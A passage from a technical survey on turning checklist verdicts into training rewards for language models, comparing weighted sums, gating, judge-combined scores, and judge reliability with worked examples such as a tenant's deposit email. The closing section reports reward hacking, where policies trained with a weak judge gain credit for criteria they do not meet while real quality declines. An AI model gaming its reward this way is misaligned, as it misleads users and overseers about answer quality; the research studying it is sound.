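The parts have to be combined into a single score before training, because DPO needs one winner per pair and GRPO needs one number per response. Different ways of combining the same verdicts can produce different winners. Motwani and colleagues gave the newest criterion half the weight.

### The weighted sum

Most checklist methods give each criterion a weight and add up the weights of the criteria that a response meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for yes/no criteria:

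$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}\right)$$

Here sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion i holds and 0 if not, and wᵢ is its weight. A criterion that describes something to avoid has a negative weight. Only positive weights count in the denominator, so a response that meets every positive criterion and incurs no penalty scores 1. The clip turns any negative result into 0.

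Suppose three positive criteria for the deposit email have weights of 100, 60 and 40, and citing a nonexistent law has a weight of −80. An email that meets all three but cites the "Deposit Restitution Act" scores (200 − 80) / 200, or 0.6. A developer could instead award 80 points for avoiding nonexistent laws, which would give the email 200 / 280, or about 0.71. Both versions rank responses to the same request in the same order, except that clipping gives every response with a negative total a score of 0 in the first version.

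In a weighted sum, meeting less important criteria can make up for missing an essential one. For example, a checklist for a tenant's email might give a weight of 100 to asking for the deposit, and 75 each to being short, being polite and being addressed to the landlord. Email A is short, polite and correctly addressed but never mentions the deposit, so it scores 225 / 325, or 0.69. Email B asks for the deposit and is short, but it is rude and has no addressee, so it scores 175 / 325, or 0.54. Email B could at least get the tenant's money back, but training would favour Email A.

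A larger weight can prevent this only if it exceeds the sum of all the other weights, which is 225 here. On a list of 20 items, a weight that large would leave the other 19 with little influence.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a test of this problem on an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the weighted sum by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Naming a checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. An answer that lost its key recommendation but named a checklist item could therefore score higher than the original.

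### Requiring every item, or only the essentials

Other rules treat the two emails differently.

| Rule | Email A (fails only the essential) | Email B (meets the essential and one other) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Every item required | 0 | 0 |
| Essential required, then weighted sum | 0 | 0.54 |
| One score from a judge who reads the list | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |

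He and colleagues required responses to meet every item when they trained Llama 4 Maverick, which already passed about half of the lists in their benchmark. This rule is harder to learn from when the policy is weaker or the list is longer. If a policy meets each item 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, it passes an 8-item list about 17 percent of the time and a 20-item list about 1 percent of the time. With GRPO and groups of eight, every response would fail the 20-item list in about 91 percent of groups, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups.

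Gating on the essential items means that a response scores 0 if it fails any of them, while the other items still earn partial credit. But someone has to decide which items are essential, and wrongly marking one of them as failed gives a good response a 0.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* defines an acceptable response as one that meets every item, but its method trains on a weighted average of the item scores. When two responses both fail, the one that came closer can still score higher, so the policy can improve before it ever completes a list. However, training on the average doesn't enforce the definition. Because the judge scores each item from 0 to 100, an unacceptable response can score higher than an acceptable one. With four equally weighted items, an acceptable response that scores 80 on every item averages 80, while a response that scores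 100 on three items but fails the fourth with a 30 averages 82.5.

### Choosing the weights

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA set the weights in HelpSteer2's "goodness" score as follows:

$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

These weights were chosen because they best separated the preferred from the rejected responses in RewardBench. The weights therefore come from a set of overall preferences and stay the same whether the user wants a poem or help with a tax form. Complexity and verbosity get no weight.

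The formula also counts one quality nearly twice, because correctness and helpfulness ratings are almost the same in HelpSteer2. Together they account for 1.45 of the 1.9 points of weight, or 76 percent. A checklist can accidentally do the same. If its items are whether the email requests the deposit, whether its purpose is clear and whether the landlord would know what to do, an email that omits the request fails all three for one fault. That may be desirable when the repeated quality is essential, but three overlapping items about the greeting would give a minor quality too much weight. Weights assigned to each item separately can't correct for this.

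A fixed formula can't adapt to the request either. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, addressed this with ArmoRM, one of the reward models that RLCF competed against. It predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and safety, and a small second network reads the prompt and decides how much each one counts:

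$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\bigl(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}\bigr)$$

Here rᵢ is the predicted rating and gᵢ(x) is its weight for prompt x. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Safety should get a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and a small one when a student asks for help with algebra. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so the term with λᵢ subtracts enough of the verbosity rating from each of the others to bring their correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset.

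ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model that supplied its starting parameters. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the changing weights, because ArmoRM also learned from additional ratings and preferences, and no version with fixed weights was included. The second network learns to set the weights from pairs in which one response is preferred overall, so overall judgments still determine how much each part counts. The design also makes the reward harder to inspect. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for examining reward models, points out that no single set of weights describes ArmoRM's behaviour across prompts.

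For checklists, a language model usually assigns the importance of each item, as in RLCF. But *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when judges give graded scores, an item's weight isn't the same as its influence. Its influence is its weight times the gap between the average scores of responses that meet it and those that don't. Suppose a judge gives emails an average of 95 if they meet a word limit and 5 if they miss it, but 75 if their tone is good and 55 if it is bad. With equal weights, the word limit counts four and a half times as much as the tone. If judges generally give smaller score gaps for tone than for format, equal weights will favour the requirements that are easiest to check.

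Evening out the gaps made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as judge, the share of response groups in the PointRubric dataset ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent. Fan and colleagues explain that dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's errors on that item. They got better rankings by capping how far any one item could separate two responses. However, the right order in this test depends only on how many criteria each response meets, so the test doesn't measure whether higher-ranked responses are more helpful.

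### Rubrics as Rewards

A developer can avoid choosing a formula by letting the judge combine the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, Scale AI, 2025; ICLR 2026) compares this approach with a weighted sum.

The researchers collected 20,166 medical prompts and 20,625 science prompts, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o wrote the medical checklists and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the science ones, with an average of 7.5 items per prompt. Both models were given the reference answers as a substitute for expert guidance, and labelled each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per prompt and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

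In the explicit version, the judge gives a yes/no verdict on each item, and a formula adds up the verdicts using weights that Gunjal and colleagues set by hand: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole list and gives the response one score from 1 to 10.

With the explicit version, a wrong answer can score higher than a right one, as one of the medical lists shows. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 to begin with, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The list marks applying the formula as essential and using the patient's data as important, so a response that does both and then recommends all 780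 gets 1.7 of the 5.3 available points, or 0.32. A response that just states the right dose meets one essential item and gets 0.19. The list also has a separate item for showing the calculation, so it rewards much the same arithmetic several times.

The implicit version had the best results overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, it scored up to 31 percent higher in relative terms than a policy trained on the judge's 1–10 score without a list. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7 percent. Gunjal and colleagues found the weighted sum easier to interpret but brittle. Applying four generic criteria, such as correctness and concision, to every prompt worked less well than using a list written for each prompt.

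They ran a further comparison using only HealthBench, with about 3,500 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. In each version that used a list, the judge gave a single score.

| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's score without a list | 23.9 |
| Judge's score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Generated list, written without the reference answer | 32.0 |
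| List written by people | 34.8 |
| Generated list, written with the reference answer | 35.9 |

The list clearly made the judge's score a better training signal, but most of the gain disappeared when the judge without a list could see a reference answer. The benefit also varied with the judge. In a test with medical prompts, a list raised the trained policy's score from 22.0 to 26.7 when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged, but only from 24.9 to 25.0 with the 14-billion-parameter version. HealthBench also uses checklists, and GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the main test. GPQA-Diamond is a more independent test because its questions have fixed answers. Nobody compared whole responses without knowing which method had produced them.

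The implicit version's lead suggests that the list and the overall score help in different ways. The list draws the judge's attention to things it might otherwise overlook. The overall score lets the judge decide how much each failure matters in a particular response, and perhaps consider something that isn't on the list. For example, a judge could treat the wrong dose of bicarbonate as decisive, whatever else the response gets right. The lead may also come partly from poorly chosen weights or the finer scale. The implicit version still hides how the judge weighs each item, and if the judge favors long answers, the list doesn't remove that bias.

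### The same criteria under different rules

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes an experiment that compares more rules. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with GRPO and kept the wording of the criteria fixed in several versions. One of these sorts the criteria into between two and five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient, and pays for a group only if everything in it holds:

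$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here qᵢ is 1 if the response complies with criterion i, and Wₖ is the total weight of group k, ignoring minus signs. If the response fails any criterion in the group, the product is 0. Suppose a group of three equally weighted criteria is worth 0.3 of the reward. A response gets the full 0.3 for meeting all three and nothing for meeting only one or two, whereas under a weighted sum each criterion met would add 0.1.

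The table gives each policy two scores, both from the same language model. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each request, which resemble the criteria used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria that training didn't use, such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear.

| How the reward combined the criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
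|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups that must hold, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score from a judge who reads the list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups that must hold, rewritten | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One yes/no verdict on all the groups | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Changing the weights made almost no difference, but every alternative to the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 9 to 11 points. The judge's single score did as well as the more elaborate groups, which supports Gunjal and colleagues' finding, here using a different policy and judge. The rewritten groups also contain failure clauses, which void the group if the response has a particular fault, such as delaying urgent care. With a single yes/no verdict, all the responses within about two thirds of the response groups in training received the same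 reward, which probably explains the lower coverage.

All of the trained policies remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the rest of the loss to points still being added across groups. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version with a single verdict adds no points together and does no better. Unless the judge itself let strengths offset failures, about 17 points of the loss must come from something else, perhaps the criteria. The rule for combining criteria also mattered less in science, where regrouping the original criteria or scoring them as a whole recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups.

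### Comparing responses criterion by criterion

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, a project led by Alibaba's Qwen team, compare responses in pairs. Their judge first describes how two responses differ, then writes criteria that fit those differences. For each criterion k, it gives a verdict vₖ from −2 (the first response is much worse) to 2 (much better), and a formula combines the verdicts:

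$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The judge only has to decide which email is more polite, not what a 70 for politeness means. If only one email cites an invented law, the difference can prompt a criterion that nobody would have written beforehand, but there is no such difference if both emails cite it. To save computing, training compares one randomly chosen response with each of the others in its group, so a group of eight needs seven comparisons instead of 28.

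A weighted average of verdicts still lets a win on one criterion make up for a loss on another, although Jia and colleagues present this method as a way to avoid adding up absolute scores. Suppose the judge applied the earlier four criteria to Emails A and B and gave a 2 or −2 wherever they differed. Email A would lose on the request for the deposit, tie on length, and win on politeness and address. Its score would be (−200 + 0 + 150 + 150) / 325, or about 0.31, so it would still win. The system allows hard gates for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, and its general guidelines can list failures that the judge must not excuse.

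Jia and colleagues report the best results on four reward-model benchmarks and steady gains when their system replaces an ordinary reward model in training. They refined the guidelines by testing them on about 2,000 pairs and keeping the versions that agreed most often with human preferences. As with ArmoRM and the goodness score, overall judgments shaped how the parts count.

### When simple sums beat experts

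A well-known result in psychology seems to favour the weighted sum. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed cases in which simple formulas predicted outcomes better than experts did. In one, researchers at the University of Oregon tried to predict how faculty would rate 111 graduate students several years after admission. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, though this figure covers only 23 students. A regression on test scores, grades and the selectivity of each student's college reached 0.38 on students it hadn't been fitted to. An equally weighted sum of the same three measures reached 0.48.

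Dawes explains that people are good at choosing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one example, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a weighted combination of the doctors' own codings did. Equal weights often do well because fitted weights are unstable unless there are at least 15 or 20 cases for each measure. Similarly, importance labels on the checklists didn't help in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where the HealthBench score went from 37.2 with the labels to 38.8 without them.

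But Dawes's conditions only partly hold for checklists. He compared a formula with a person when both used the same coded information. A judge who reads the whole email also sees what the checklist omits, including the invented law.

Dawes also expects sums to work when a higher value on each measure predicts a better outcome, whatever the other values are. Checklists often don't meet this condition. Politeness improves an email that asks for the deposit but does little for one that doesn't. More detail helps up to a point and then makes the response worse.

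Unlike the Oregon students in Dawes's work, a policy is trained to raise its total on the formula. In ordinary responses, good qualities tend to occur together, so the exact weights matter little. An email that is polite and correctly addressed, for example, usually also asks for the money. But online training rewards any combination that raises the sum, including ones that people would rarely write, such as a thorough medical answer without the urgent advice. A formula that ranks existing responses well can therefore become a poor guide once a policy has learned to exploit it.

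Dawes's finding therefore supports using a weighted sum to choose between existing responses more than it supports using one as a reward in online training. RLCF is closer to the first use because its training used a fixed set of pairs. That may be one reason a weighted average worked there, even though it lets high scores on some parts offset low scores on others.

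## Does a checklist help a judge agree with people?

Researchers claim that graders agree with one another more often when they answer a checklist of narrow questions than when they score a whole response. They also claim that the combined answers come closer to people's overall verdict. Psychologists call a measurement's consistency its reliability, and its match with the thing it should measure its validity.

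A checklist can be perfectly reliable without being valid. If the only question about the deposit email is whether it has an even number of sentences, everyone who counts correctly will give the same answer, but that answer has nothing to do with which email the tenant would rather send. Real checklists contain milder cases, such as whether the email opens with a greeting, which everyone can check but few tenants care much about.

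A standard result in the theory of testing relates the two properties:

$$|r_{LV}| \le \sqrt{\rho_L\,\rho_V}$$

r_LV is the correlation between the checklist score L and people's overall verdict V. Each ρ is a reliability, the correlation between two independent gradings of the same responses. The formula assumes that errors in different gradings are independent. Reliability therefore sets an upper limit on validity. The sentence count has a ρ_L of 1 but zero correlation with the tenant's verdict. The limit also depends on ρ_V, so if readers hardly agree on which email is better, no checklist can match their verdicts closely.

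### Agreement among experts in InFoBench

The evidence that checklists make graders more consistent is fairly strong. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, introduced the benchmark on which Viswanathan and colleagues later tested their checklist-trained models. They score a model by the share of requirements it meets across all instructions:

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

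The name stands for "decomposed requirements following ratio". Here r_{i,j} is 1 if the response to instruction i meets requirement j and 0 if it doesn't, and m_i is the number of requirements in instruction i. Graders have to be strict. If the user wants ten one-sentence hotel reviews and one of them has two sentences, the response fails the one-sentence requirement.

Three experts in language processing graded five models' responses to 50 of the instructions. They first gave each response a score from 1 to 5, then answered the yes/no questions. Qin and colleagues used both sets of grades to decide which of two responses was better, or whether they tied, and measured the experts' agreement using a version of kappa for more than two graders.

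| Instructions | Kappa, scores from 1 to 5 | Kappa, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 easy | 0.241 | 0.537 |
| 25 hard | 0.302 | 0.493 |
| All 50 | 0.284 | 0.532 |

The experts agreed with one another much more when they used the questions. Some of the increase may come from the order of the tasks, because they had read and scored every response before they reached the questions. The kappas also measure only this agreement, not whether the checklist totals matched the experts' own overall scores.

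Qin and colleagues then had GPT-4 answer the same questions. It matched the majority of the experts 89 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for crowdworkers, and it cost $19.40 instead of an estimated $1,416 for the experts. But a few wrong answers can change which of two responses wins, and GPT-4's answers led to the same result as the experts' in only 59 percent of pairs. They reversed the winner in 3 percent, and in the rest one set of answers produced a tie and the other a winner.

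A preference for questions that graders agree on can also exclude the questions closest to the user's purpose. One of the easy instructions asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and its checklist includes whether the questionnaire would be helpful. Qin and colleagues see such questions as a weakness because people disagree about what "helpful" means, and they wrote the hard instructions partly to avoid them. This should make grading more consistent, but the user wanted a helpful questionnaire. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark concentrates on explicit intentions and doesn't cover truthfulness or harmlessness.

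### When judges agree only with one another

Language models used as judges can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure that clarifies the wording of checklists from existing benchmarks without human labels. The clearer wording made the judges agree more with one another, but not with people. Judges may share a shortcut, such as treating a confident legal citation as a sign of quality, and clearer wording wouldn't necessarily remove it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study with a similar result, in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

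Disagreement among judges can still help identify bad criteria. *Agreement Without Alignment* also cites CalibratedRubric, a method that removes items on which judges disagree. Removing them raised agreement with human labels on the JudgmentBench benchmark. An item that judges answer inconsistently is probably not useful, but consistent answers don't show that an item matters to the user.

### Tests of generated checklists

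In 2024 Cook and colleagues proposed TICK, in which a language model writes the checklist for a judge, and reported that such checklists improved the judge's agreement with human ratings. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) asked in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* whether a judge needs a checklist for every response.

Furuhashi and colleagues had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways, one of which used TICK's prompt. Eight judges, from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, evaluated each case ten times with and without the checklists. The researchers also tried giving a judge the checklist only when its verdicts without one were inconsistent, on the theory that a checklist would help most there.

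The judges were compared with people on two datasets. The first, LLMBar, has 885 pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one. Selective checklist use significantly improved accuracy in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and list-writing method, and six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist at all. The second dataset has 250 InFoBench responses that experts scored from 1 to 5. Selective use brought no significant improvement there in any combination.

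The results may differ partly because LLMBar's human judgments are more consistent. LLMBar's annotators agreed on more than 90 percent of pairs, while the InFoBench experts' scores correlated at only 0.353 on the easy instructions and 0.519 on the hard ones. Noisy human scores make a small improvement hard to detect, especially with only 250 responses. LLMBar also includes pairs designed to mislead language models, and directing a judge's attention to the instruction should help most on those pairs.

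No method of writing the checklists was best for every judge, but two did fairly well on both measures. One was to ask for questions that anticipate the content of a good answer, such as whether the response gives Mount Everest's height as 8,849 metres, and the other was to have GPT-4o criticise and rewrite its first draft. Both tend to produce more specific questions, though Furuhashi and colleagues didn't test specificity separately from the other differences between the methods.

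### Good lists and misleading lists

A bad checklist can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no list. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to compare responses, then gave them checklists written by the models they had started from. The test used the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response in each pair has the more attractive style. They measured how a list r changed the probability that the judge gave to the correct choice l:

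$$\Delta = p(l \mid c, r) - p(l \mid c)$$

The symbol c stands for the prompt and both responses. Δ was close to zero for most lists. Kawabata and Sugawara then sampled five lists for each pair and had GPT-5 rate them from 1 to 5. The table shows the judges' accuracy on 300 pairs that had at least one good list and one bad one.

| Checklist given to the judge | Tulu3-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
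| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Chosen at random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Rated 1 or 2 | 39.6 | 49.3 |

The random lists made little difference on average because they included both good and bad ones. In this experiment, a good list fitted the intent of the request and contained specific questions on which the two responses differed. One request was for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays without extra data structures. The good list included a question about whether the program obeyed that restriction. The bad list both required and forbade storing the results in a list.

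The ratings make good lists look more useful than they would be in practice. GPT-5 saw both responses, and its instructions were to give high ratings to lists that would lead to the correct judgment. A list could therefore get a 5 for favouring the response GPT-5 judged better. Without a stronger model to compare the responses first, it would be harder to tell which lists to trust.

The models that wrote the lists also saw both responses, so a list can pass that model's verdict on them to the judge. For a mathematics problem whose answer is 72, one list included the question of whether the response gave 72 or an incorrect value such as 120. When Qwen3-32B wrote the lists, the Tulu3 judge's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 70.4 percent. Part of that increase may have come from Qwen3-32B solving problems that the smaller judge couldn't.

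Kawabata and Sugawara's own method, C2, trains the list writer to avoid misleading lists and the judge to disregard them. For each pair of responses with a known preference, a model writes 16 lists, and the researchers select the one that helps the judge most and the one that misleads it most. The list writer learns from these examples through DPO. The judge learns to label each list helpful or misleading, and if it labels a list misleading, it compares the responses again without the list.

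C2 raised average accuracy from 55.0 to 58.3 percent with Tulu3 and from 74.7 to 78.5 percent with Qwen3. Learning to reject lists mattered slightly more than learning to write them. When the share of good lists fell from nine in ten to one in ten, the ordinary Qwen3 judge's accuracy dropped from 73 to 52 percent, while C2's dropped from 76 to 70 percent.

Kawabata and Sugawara also checked 80 lists from the original Qwen3 model and 80 from the trained writer, without knowing which was which. Training raised the share of lists with no error from 35 to 52.5 percent. Vague lists fell from 33.8 to 5 percent, and lists that omitted a key requirement fell from 21.3 to 10 percent. But lists with demands beyond the user's request rose from 12.5 to 18.8 percent, perhaps because an extra demand can help tell two responses apart even if the user never wanted it.

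### Learning criteria from preferences

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues also derive checklists from known preferences. They give a language model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and it writes two kinds of criteria. "Hard rules" cover what the user explicitly asked for, and "principles" cover broader qualities that explain the preference. In one example, the user wants the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred response is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." The model uses this contrast to write a principle that the response should preserve the original meaning while negating it.

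Liu and colleagues keep a checklist only if the model that wrote it picks the preferred response when using it. They then train one model to write checklists from the prompt alone and another to judge with them. Unlike C2's checklist writer, theirs never sees the responses, so its checklists can't contain a verdict on them.

They also tested commercial models, having Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite choose between responses with and without a checklist from GPT-4.1 Mini.

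| Test | Judge alone | Judge with a list |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 13.2 | 42.5 |
| InFoBench, converted to pairs | 72.9 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 71.2 | 79.2 |
| HelpSteer3, human preferences | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 89.6 | 79.6 |

The checklist helped greatly where the correct choice depends on explicit constraints, as in the InFoBench pairs, where one response meets every constraint and the other breaks some. It made almost no difference on HelpSteer3's human preferences and lowered accuracy by 10 points on ordinary chat. The lists also brought in a second model, so the gains don't come only from splitting the judgment. The results on overall preferences, including RLCF's weaker scores on RewardBench, are less consistent than the survey by Chen and colleagues suggests. It describes checklist items as consistently better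 than single-score reward models.

Training brought larger gains. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter system averaged 70.1 across their tests, while the untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 57.7 when it wrote checklists and judged with them. On HelpSteer3, the scores were 67.0 and 60.8. Because they trained both the checklist writer and the judge, these figures don't show how much of the gain came from better checklists.

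Jia and colleagues also warn that checklists derived from preferred and rejected responses may inherit quirks of the preference data. If annotators tended to choose longer emails, the model might generate a principle such as "the response should be thorough" to explain their choices. The consistency check would keep this principle because it predicts the annotators' choices.

### What overall ratings overlook

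Such biases matter because every comparison with human preferences treats those preferences as the correct answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well overall ratings reflect particular errors. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked each response for ten kinds of error. The tasks were summarizing news, describing products and writing how-to guides.

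Hosking and colleagues fitted a regression to predict the overall ratings from the errors. Six of the ten kinds of error lowered the rating, and refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's material had much less effect. The regression found no effect for the other four kinds, but each appeared in fewer than 1 percent of responses, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

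Readers might give factual errors little weight because they don't mind them or because they don't notice them. A second experiment suggests that they don't notice them. Hidden instructions made models answer either assertively or cautiously, and the researchers checked a sample of the responses for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed many of the factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more in assertive responses. Assertiveness also correlated with the overall rating, at 0.68. The researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. Still, the result fits the deposit email, where the invented act sounds authoritative and takes effort to look up.

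Asking about each error separately didn't remove this problem, since the crowdworkers who missed the errors were answering a direct yes/no question about factual accuracy. Hosking and colleagues also included some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Annotators were supposed to judge facts independently of the request, so the mismatch shouldn't have affected their answers, but they marked more factual errors in these responses. This is more direct evidence of a halo effect than the correlation between HelpSteer2's correctness and helpfulness ratings.

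Later studies differ on how much such problems distort preference data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Many recorded preferences may therefore depend more on who did the rating than on any stable opinion. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest length bias in its data, where preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Length, sentiment and politeness individually had little influence, so simple biases like these can't account for most of the preferences in that dataset.

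### Correcting a bias or missing the intent

When a checklist's result differs from people's overall verdict, either the checklist or the verdict may be wrong. Furuhashi and colleagues removed checklist items one at a time and found many whose removal brought a small judge's scores closer to the human ones. They reviewed 102 of these apparently harmful items and considered more than 85 percent usable, and 77 percent of the usable ones matched criteria that people had written. They suspect that the human scores were inconsistent. But the judge may have answered a reasonable question wrongly, or the item may have covered something that people list as a requirement but barely consider when they score the whole response. Reviewing the wording of the items can't show which explanation is right.

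Carefully judging the responses again can show whether the original verdict was a mistake. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) had four annotators, two of whom wrote the paper, re-judge pairs from an Anthropic preference dataset without knowing the original choices. A statistical method had flagged these pairs as probably biased, and the results suggested that biased labels are not uncommon. If careful readers who have looked up the law agree with the checklist rather than the first annotators, the checklist has probably corrected an error.

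Researchers can also change one feature of a response and see whether this affects preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) collected human judgments in this way for structure, jargon, length and flattery. Someone still has to decide which features should matter. A preference for courteous wording would be a bias in a test of factual accuracy, but a tenant writing an email to a landlord probably wants the wording to be courteous.

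Another test would be to show annotators the checklist's results and ask them to choose again. If they drop the polished email after learning that the act doesn't exist, they had overlooked something they care about. If they still prefer it to a blunt email after learning that the blunt one is shorter, the checklist probably gives brevity too much weight. Hosking and colleagues found that priming affects annotators, so some annotators should also hear an irrelevant objection, to measure how many change their minds merely because someone raised a point.

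All three tests rely on people who are guessing what the tenant wanted. In Dawes's example of Hodgkin's disease, survival times provided a measure that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. For the deposit email, researchers could ask tenants which version they would send, then record which one gets the deposit back.

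## What goes wrong when a model is trained on a checklist?

A checklist whose scores closely match people's judgments of existing emails can still fail as a reward once a policy is trained on it. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the list may omit something that matters, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They work at Scale AI, as do several of the researchers behind *Rubrics as Rewards*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt came with a weighted checklist from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated checklists.

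In each field, one run used a weak judge and another a strong one. A panel of more capable models from three companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the results but took no part in training. The table compares the two training judges' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained model.

| Training judge | Agrees with panel, medicine | Agrees with panel, science | Credits what the panel rejects, medicine | Credits what the panel rejects, science |
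|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The weak judge is a realistic choice because the judge has to grade every response during training, and a weak one is much cheaper to run. The panel and the training judge graded the same responses against the same lists with the same formula, so any gap between their scores comes from differences between the judges.

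### Credit for criteria the response doesn't meet

With the weak judge, the training score increased sharply while the panel's score levelled off. On medical test prompts, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of the policy's new credit was undeserved. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts, and they picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

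$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{c \in N} w_c\, J_c}{\sum_{c \in N} w_c}$$

Here N is the set of criteria, across all test prompts, that the training judge newly credits at a given check. The weight of criterion c is w_c, and J_c is 1 if all three panel members reject it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria for the deposit email, with weights of 100, 60 and 40, and the panel unanimously rejects the one with weight 60. The exploitation rate is then 60 / 200, or 30 percent.

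| Field | Weak judge, first check to last | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

The strong judge's rate showed no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge and larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39 percent and rose about 25 percentage points. Using a more capable policy therefore didn't prevent the problem.

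A rising rate of undeserved credit doesn't prove that the policy was making more use of the judge's mistakes. If 10 of 25 new credits are undeserved, the rate is 40 percent. If the policy then stops improving and earns only 5 deserved credits and the same number of undeserved ones as before, the rate rises to 67 percent.

Better evidence of harm comes from HealthBench, where a different model graded the answers against physicians' criteria. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level. If the weak judge's mistakes had only added noise to the measurements, the answers shouldn't have become worse.

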